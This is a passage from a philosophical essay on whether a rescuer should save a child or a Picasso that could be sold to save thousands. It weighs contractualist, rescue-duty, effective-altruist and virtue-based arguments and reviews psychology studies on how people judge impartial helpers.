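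Frick supports judging claims by prospects with another case. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Someone choosing for one child alone would reasonably pick the second vaccine. Frick concludes that the second vaccine is also the right choice for the million, although about a thousand will die, because it was in every child's interest when the choice was made.

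In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), Caspar Hare supports this kind of reasoning. He argues that people should do what is best in expectation for each person, since dealing with a group may consist of many dealings with individuals. But this principle doesn't settle what to do in the fire, where the choice that is best for the child is worse for everyone else. To favour the child, Frick also needs the ban on adding claims together.

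In *Risking Life and Limb*, Michael Otsuka rejects Frick's way of measuring claims. He argues that a complaint about harm should be discounted by the chance that someone will suffer it, whoever that turns out to be, and not by each person's separate chance. If the rescuer leaves the painting, some people will almost certainly die for lack of nets. On this view, we should not give their deaths less weight just because nobody can name them.

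Rüger gives a case that supports Otsuka. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, 25 of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose whether he fires at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with permanent disfigurement. On a scale from 0 (death) to 10 (full health), a disfigured life scores 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her, because her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's.

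If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is where, and each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of being behind heavy glass. If the villain fires at the ordinary box, each has an expected score of (25/26 × 10), or 9.62. If he fires at the others, each has an expected score of (1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5), or 9.52. On Frick's view, you must now let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should matter, and it is hard to disagree. Frick could accept the result, since every hostage would have chosen it beforehand, but then a view designed to protect individuals from large numbers of smaller claims would permit one person's death to prevent injuries to other people's faces.

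Frick also accepts that his argument has limits. If there were a thousand other miners, the safety work would be expected to save twenty lives, and Frick agrees that at some number of expected deaths, which may be more or less than twenty, the employer should let Jones die. He would supplement contractualism with a concern for people's well-being in general. He doesn't say exactly where the limit lies, but it is hard to believe it is above ten thousand. His argument could justify rescuing the family from MacAskill's garage when selling the picture would save only a few more people, but it probably can't justify leaving the Picasso.

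Uncertainty about the number of deaths doesn't do much to strengthen the child's claim either. Rüger calculates that, in the original mine, there is only about a 60 per cent chance that at least two workers would die, so someone who cares about actual deaths might still rescue Jones. The total is far more predictable with ten million people. If the deaths were independent, the number prevented would almost always be within about 300 of 10,000.

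A more moderate defence allows claims to be added together. In *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson argues that an extra chance of survival usually matters more when it goes to someone who has little chance, much as a pair of shoes matters more to someone who has none. Raising one trapped miner's chance from zero to nearly 100 per cent can therefore be better than raising a hundred safer miners' chances by nearly one percentage point each, even though the expected number of lives saved is about the same.

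This seems a reasonable way to break a tie, but the Picasso case is not close to a tie, because the ten million small improvements add up to ten thousand times the child's improvement. For the child to win, each bit of survival chance would have to count less than one ten-thousandth as much for the ten million people as it does, on average, for the child. Stefánsson doesn't propose a difference that large. He defends favouring identified people over a somewhat greater number of statistical ones, and suggests that extra chances may become more valuable again when someone is very close to certain survival. Tomi Francis objects that Frick's kind of view gives identified victims "an implausible degree of priority".

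### Appiah's suit

Perhaps the child's claim rests on a duty of rescue, the duty to save someone in an emergency when one can do so with moderate sacrifice. In *Cosmopolitanism* (2006), Appiah used this idea against Singer's argument from the drowning child. Singer holds that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a child from a pond should, for the same reason, give money to save children abroad. Appiah replied that if the reason were simply to prevent as much suffering and death as possible, the rescuer would have to let the child drown, sell the unruined suit, and donate the money to save more children. Appiah would ruin the suit, and he proposed instead that the person best placed to prevent something terrible should do so if it requires little sacrifice.

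As an example, the suit has an advantage over the painting because its owner is plainly free to sell it. But few suits would sell for enough to save even two people, so the Picasso is the harder test of Appiah's principle.

The principle explains why the child would have a personal grievance, which is part of its appeal. *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare 2012) includes ignoring someone's S.O.S. among the ordinary ways of wronging that person. A child calling from a window could reasonably complain that the rescuer heard and walked away. If the rescuer takes the child and lets the painting burn, ten thousand people die whom the painting would have saved, but none of them will ever know this. Still, people can have a grievance without knowing it. Someone who dies because an official secretly threw away their medicine has a grievance even if nobody finds out.

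The usual reason for requiring more in emergencies than in charity is the burden on the helper. Emergencies are rare, so rescuing people from them takes up little of anyone's life, while a duty to save every distant stranger might never end. This reason doesn't apply in the version where the painting is sold, because either choice takes only the effort of carrying the child or the painting out of the house, and the rescuer has no further sacrifice to make after the sale.

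In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), Theron Pummer argues that donating to save distant strangers is morally akin to rescuing people nearby. Pummer also argues that even when the sacrifice involved makes it permissible not to help at all, it is often wrong to help less when one could help more. For example, someone may be allowed to stay out of a dangerous building, but if they go in, it would be wrong to save only one person when saving two would be no harder. Pummer allows people some freedom to pursue their own lives, both because helping can demand too much sacrifice and because autonomy matters. Neither consideration gives the rescuer much reason to save the child instead of the painting, unless living with the memory of leaving the child counts as a serious sacrifice.

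Appiah's defenders can reply that the rescuer owes a duty to the child in particular, and that this duty doesn't compete with every other use of the rescuer's time. But the duty must sometimes yield when more lives are at stake, or it would be wrong to leave one child to free a hundred from a second fire. This leaves open whether the duty can also yield to statistical lives.

Imagine a driver taking the only supply of a medicine to a city where an epidemic will kill ten thousand people without it. Nobody yet knows who will fall ill. The driver passes a burning house with a child inside, but the medicine will spoil if the driver stops. Driving on would be dreadful, but many people would probably think it right. If so, they don't believe that a child in an emergency has a stronger claim than any number of statistical lives. If they still object to saving the painting, it must be for another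 reason, perhaps that it has to be sold first, or that the driver already had the job of delivering the medicine.

### Whether effective altruism requires saving the painting

In his 2017 column *It's called effective altruism*, Fraser praised the movement's use of evidence but objected to the utilitarianism he saw behind it. He argued that it could neglect individual rights and family ties, and that it reduced different human needs to a single measure. In the reply about the bag of cash, which Giving Compass excerpted, Foster also argued that effective altruists needn't think the right act can always be calculated. They need only think that people should give in the most effective way, so far as they can calculate it.

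Foster's reply fairly answers the charge that effective altruism is utilitarianism under another name. But the fire case still partly concerns effective altruism, because a painting that the rescuer may sell for charity is a resource for helping others, and effective altruists have views about how to use such resources.

The 2020 thread raised the question of whether effective altruism entails saving the Picasso. MacAskill's "The Definition of Effective Altruism" (2019) defines it as the project of finding out how to do the most good, tentatively understood as well-being counted impartially, and acting on the findings. This definition doesn't require any particular level of sacrifice or override moral constraints. An effective altruist who accepts the arithmetic should therefore agree that saving the Picasso does more good, but the definition doesn't settle whether the rescuer must save it.

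In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) similarly argues that effective altruism, like utilitarianism, holds that doing more good is better when all else is equal. But it doesn't require people to reject constraints "against instrumental harm", and it can let them meet special obligations first. He also separates what is best from what deserves criticism. A rescuer who saves the child might do less good than possible without deserving blame.

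A duty of rescue differs from the constraint Chappell mentions, which is against instrumental harm, or harming someone as a means to an end, as when a surgeon kills one patient to transplant the organs into five others. The rescuer doesn't start the fire, and the child's death contributes nothing to the sale. The plan would work just as well if the child escaped through a back window. That constraint therefore gives the rescuer no reason to leave the painting.

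In a broader sense, though, a constraint is any moral limit on what a person may do to bring about a better result. A duty to save the child would be a constraint if it still applied when breaking it would save more lives. MacAskill's definition allows an effective altruist to accept such a duty, so his answer to Fraser reflects his own moral views as well as the aims of the movement.

Chappell gives a reason to be wary of the idea that the child in front of you has a stronger claim. The head of Oxfam GB had objected that concentrating on the cheapest places to educate children would abandon children in South Sudan. Chappell replied that a charity that can't help everyone will leave some people without help whatever it does. If it could educate either 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing the 100 would leave 900 more children without schooling. Someone who says that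 a rescuer who takes the Picasso abandons the child has to explain why leaving the painting doesn't abandon ten thousand people. An effective altruist who appeals to a duty of rescue must also limit it to emergencies. If it extended to every needy person nearby, it would give donors a reason to favour local charities over the ones abroad that effective altruists usually recommend.

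## What saving the painting would show about the rescuer

Suppose a man runs out of the burning house with the Picasso, intending to keep it, and the child dies. A month later he feels ashamed, sells the painting and gives all the money to a malaria charity. This achieves the good results MacAskill wants, but almost everyone will blame the man and think badly of him. A second rescuer, who has never heard of malaria nets, saves the child without stopping to think. She does far less good than he does but deserves only praise.

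We can therefore ask separately which act is best, whether the rescuer deserves blame, and what kind of person it is good to be. The argument for selling the painting addresses the first question, but much of the horror at its conclusion may be a reaction to the kind of person who could act on it.

### Harris's objection

Sam Harris argued in a 2016 conversation with MacAskill on his podcast that, given ordinary human psychology, someone able to leave the child would be frightening. Most people could not bring themselves to do it, and a person who could would probably lack the compassion that others rely on every day. Having such people around is itself a consequence, so consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have to count it. They therefore can't dismiss this objection as easily as an appeal to rights or duties.

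The argument has some force as an argument about character. Suppose one person in a million ever gets the chance to save a painting worth ten thousand lives. Willingness to take the painting would then save an average of 0.01 lives per person. If that willingness came from a coldness that also gave each person a 2 per cent chance of someday leaving a neighbour to die, twice as many lives would be lost as saved. But the result changes if the willingness comes from concern for distant people, because that concern would also lead to ordinary giving. A single $5,000 donation in a lifetime would save one life, fifty times as many as the coldness would lose. These figures are invented, but they show that Harris's conclusion depends on why the rescuer is able to leave the child.

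The objection is weaker against the single act of saving the painting. Saving the Picasso would be the worse choice only if the effects on the rescuer and on everyone who hears the story were as bad as about 9,999 deaths. A callous rescuer also would not become kind by saving the child once.

In another variant, the child in the fire is one of Harris's own daughters. Harris worried that people moving towards equal concern for everyone might first become callous. They could learn to care about strangers' children as much as their own, but it is easier to care about their own as little as most people care about strangers'. Mrs Jellyby, in Dickens's *Bleak House*, devotes herself to a distant African tribe and neglects her family.

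The lesson that made donors less generous to Rokia, and no more generous to anyone else, slightly supports the worry, though the main effect in that experiment later failed to replicate. However, *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, which treats impartial helping and willingness to harm as separate parts of utilitarian thinking, found that support for impartial helping is closely tied to empathic concern. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) also rejects a trade-off between the two. These findings make Mrs Jellyby look untypical, but they don't rule out a temporary callous stage, which researchers could detect only by following people as their views changed.

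### Wrong acts and good people

MacAskill replied that nobody should blame a rescuer for saving the child, and that the best character may sometimes lead to the wrong act. Parfit had developed this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and called it "blameless wrongdoing". In his example, Clare can either give her child a benefit or give a stranger a much larger one. She helps her child because she loves the child. On a consequentialist view she acts wrongly, but it would also be wrong for her to lose the love she acts from, since losing it would make things go worse overall. Parfit concluded that she does not deserve blame.

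The rescuer who saves the child fits this description well. Compassion that strong does a great deal of good over a lifetime, and training people out of it to get a better result in one unlikely fire would be a mistake. MacAskill can accept all this and still hold that saving the painting would have been the right act.

But the concession removes much of the verdict's practical force. Parents who accept it should raise their children to be people who would save the child, and so would do the wrong thing in this fire. The rescuer at the door has no time to acquire a different character. The verdict keeps some force for a rescuer who can leave the child without losing their compassion, and it implies that onlookers should not condemn that rescuer. It also applies to people who have time to think, such as donors, although even they are limited by their psychology. Schubert and Caviola (2024),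 in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, warn that someone who works all the time to help others may burn out and help less, and they recommend habits that people can sustain.

MacAskill replied differently about Harris's daughters, saying that special obligations make one's own child a separate case. Godwin had rejected this exception, arguing that the rescuer should leave the chambermaid in the fire even if she was his mother. The exception is sensible, but if an obligation to a daughter can outweigh ten thousand lives, then the number of lives saved doesn't always determine what one should do. MacAskill then needs to explain why being a child's parent can matter that much while being a child's only possible rescuer matters so little. He could answer that a parent, unlike a passer-by, has taken on a role over years. Or he could hold that the obligation outweighs a few lives but not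 ten thousand, in which case Harris should still take the painting.

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), the British philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers want to show that morality permits him to choose her. Williams replied that if the man saves her because she is his wife and because one may save one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many". She might have hoped that the first reason would be enough. By this standard, even a father who saves his daughter has one thought too many if he first checks that his special obligations to her outweigh the painting.

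A consequentialist can answer that an act can be right for reasons the person isn't thinking about at the time, and Parfit's Clare doesn't calculate either. Williams's remark also applies less to the original case. A wife can reasonably hope for unreflective devotion from her husband. A child can also hope that a stranger won't stop to work out the cost per life saved, but they have no shared history that would make hesitation a betrayal.

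MacAskill's remaining reply was that people should weigh several moral views when making a decision, because nobody can be certain which is correct. One way is to multiply how much the choice matters on each view by one's confidence in that view. Suppose a rescuer is 10 per cent confident that the number of lives settles the matter, and 90 per cent confident in a view on which only the child has a claim and abandoning the child is as bad as a hundred deaths. The first view contributes 0.1 × 9,999, or about 1,000, in favour of the painting, and the second contributes 0.9 × 100, or 90, in favour of the child.

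This reply may strengthen the verdict on the Picasso, though it sounds like a concession. It would reverse the verdict on the $20,000 painting, where at most a few extra lives are at stake. But the reply relies on the figure of a hundred deaths, which many people who believe in a duty of rescue would reject because they think no number of distant deaths can cancel that duty.

### Feeling the pull and overriding it

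Chappell discussed the frightening rescuer in "Overriding Virtue" (2019), a chapter about people who ignore nearby need to do more good elsewhere. Someone might leave the child because the child's danger doesn't move them, or because they care deeply about the child but are even more concerned for the many others they could save. The second person has the ordinary virtue of concern for the child and overrides it, so we can't infer from the act alone that the rescuer is cold. A doctor who leaves one dying patient to treat five others after an earthquake may weep while doing it, and few would call that doctor heartless.

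This is the best answer to Harris, though it doesn't make his fear unreasonable. A bystander who sees someone step over a child and pick up a Picasso has good reason to suspect the worst, because thieves are more common than people with Chappell's kind of benevolence. The bystander could change their mind later if they learned that the rescuer had given away every penny and grieved for the child.

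In *Some thoughts on Effective Altruism*, Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who follows Stoicism, cites MacAskill's answer about the Picasso as one reason for his unease with the movement. He thinks modern moral philosophy went wrong with Kant's rules and Bentham's and Mill's calculations, and should return to virtue ethics, which starts from character and the roles people occupy. He denies that there is a single moral point of view from which it makes no difference how far away people are. He argues that he could reasonably claim special duties to the people near him, since their well-being depends more directly on what he does.

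Pigliucci's point about roles helps explain why a parent's choice differs from a stranger's, but it gives less guidance to a passer-by, who has no other role in the situation. He doesn't say what a virtuous person would do with the painting, and the answer isn't obvious, because virtue includes justice and good judgement as well as compassion. He says that virtue ethics "would not so much disagree with EA as recast the whole discussion". One of his readers added that the Stoics have chilling passages of their own, such as Epictetus likening the death of a child to the loss of a favourite cup.

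### How people judge such rescuers

Harris's claim that people would find the rescuer frightening is partly a prediction, and psychologists have tested similar cases. Most of their experiments involve a choice between helping a relative or friend and helping strangers, and none involves selling a painting.

In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) gave each of 192 people one of two stories. In one, a woman spends her weekend either cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for flooded families. In the other, a grandmother who has won $2,000 either pays for her grandson's car repair or buys malaria nets through the Against Malaria Foundation. Participants rated the woman on a scale from 1 to 7.

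| Average rating | Helped the relative | Helped the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Warm | 6.27 | 5.28 |
| Good as a friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Good as a boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Good as a political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |

People thought the woman who helped strangers was just as moral, but they wanted her less as a friend and more as a president, so they evidently don't treat a person's goodness as one thing.

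In a second experiment, with 953 people, each participant could send up to 30 cents to a partner. The experimenters doubled whatever was sent, and the partner could return some of it. Participants sent about 18.5 cents whether the partner had favoured the relative or the strangers. The partner's judgement made more difference in another kind of dilemma, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. Participants sent 20.1 cents to partners who rejected the killing and 17.2 cents to those who endorsed it. In a third experiment, 485 people played a prisoner's dilemma. In the case of the grandson and the charity, just over 70 per cent cooperated with either kind of partner, but 62 per cent would have preferred to play with someone who put the grandson first.

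The rescuer who takes the Picasso doesn't use the child as a means, so the stories about relatives are the closer match. But the child dies, while the grandson loses only a car repair, which should make the rescuer look worse than the grandparent. On the other hand, the child is a stranger rather than family, which should make the rescuer look better.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, tested a closer case, almost the same as Godwin's fire, in which a firefighter can save either his mother or a peace negotiator whose work could save many lives. Participants judged a partner who had only said what the firefighter should do, not someone who had made the rescue. Among 399 people, partners who chose the mother scored 5.50 out of 7 for warmth and those who chose the negotiator scored 3.76, with no significant difference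 in competence. In a trust game, participants gave 6.14 of ten tokens to partners who chose the mother and 4.39 to those who chose the negotiator. A further experiment with 449 people found a similar gap in trust, which disappeared among participants who strongly favoured impartial helping. This study may have found a loss of trust where Everett and colleagues found none because a mother's life was at stake, but the two studies also recruited from different countries.

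Other research suggests that people are objecting to a broken obligation. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) found that the pattern reverses in roles that require impartiality, where people think better of someone who helps a stranger instead of a relative. An early version of *Biased Benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2019) reported that people generally approve of helping both close and distant others. The four studies in the published version (2022) found that approval falls when helping someone socially distant means not helping someone closer with the same resources, even if the distant person would benefit more. People also thought worse of their relationship with such a helper and cooperated less. The effect remained when both recipients were the same physical distance away. These results support MacAskill's separate treatment of Harris's daughters, but they hardly apply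 to the child in the original case, who is as much a stranger to the rescuer as the children the money would save.

*Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant when the child is a stranger's. In seven studies, people judged donors who weighed cost-effectiveness to be less moral, and less desirable as companions, than donors who responded with empathy. This is a milder form of Harris's reaction, and it has a reasonable basis. Someone who helps whoever is suffering is probably more likely to help you than someone who first compares the options and may find a better use for the money. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* adds that people often see even simple triage, such as letting two people die to save three others, as cold or unfair.

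In *Effective altruism is logical, but too unnatural to catch on*, the psychologist Alan Jern argues that reactions like these limit how far effective altruism can spread. He grants that the world might be better if everyone practised it, but holds that it clashes with basic human morality. Leaving a child to save a painting is a sharp example of that clash. But "unnatural" may be too simple a description of what people resist. *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (2019) reports that encouraging people to rely on intuition made them less accepting of harming some people to save others, but no less accepting of impartial helping. Schubert and Caviola find that willingness to help distant people and willingness to choose the most effective help are separate traits, and that few people are strongly drawn to both. A rescuer who sells the Picasso for charity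 needs both, and an onlooker who notices only the second will see a calculating person who shows no kindness.

None of this settles which act is best. *Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right* argues that the character of the people most likely to make a judgement is an unreliable guide to whether it is sound. Someone can want a friend who would save the child and still think that rescuing the painting would have saved more people. The disapproval also has consequences. Montealegre and colleagues found that drawing attention to reputation made people more likely to give to causes that evoke more empathy but do less good per dollar. If Harris is right that consequentialists must count the harm done by frightening people, they must also count the people who die because donors are afraid of seeming cold.
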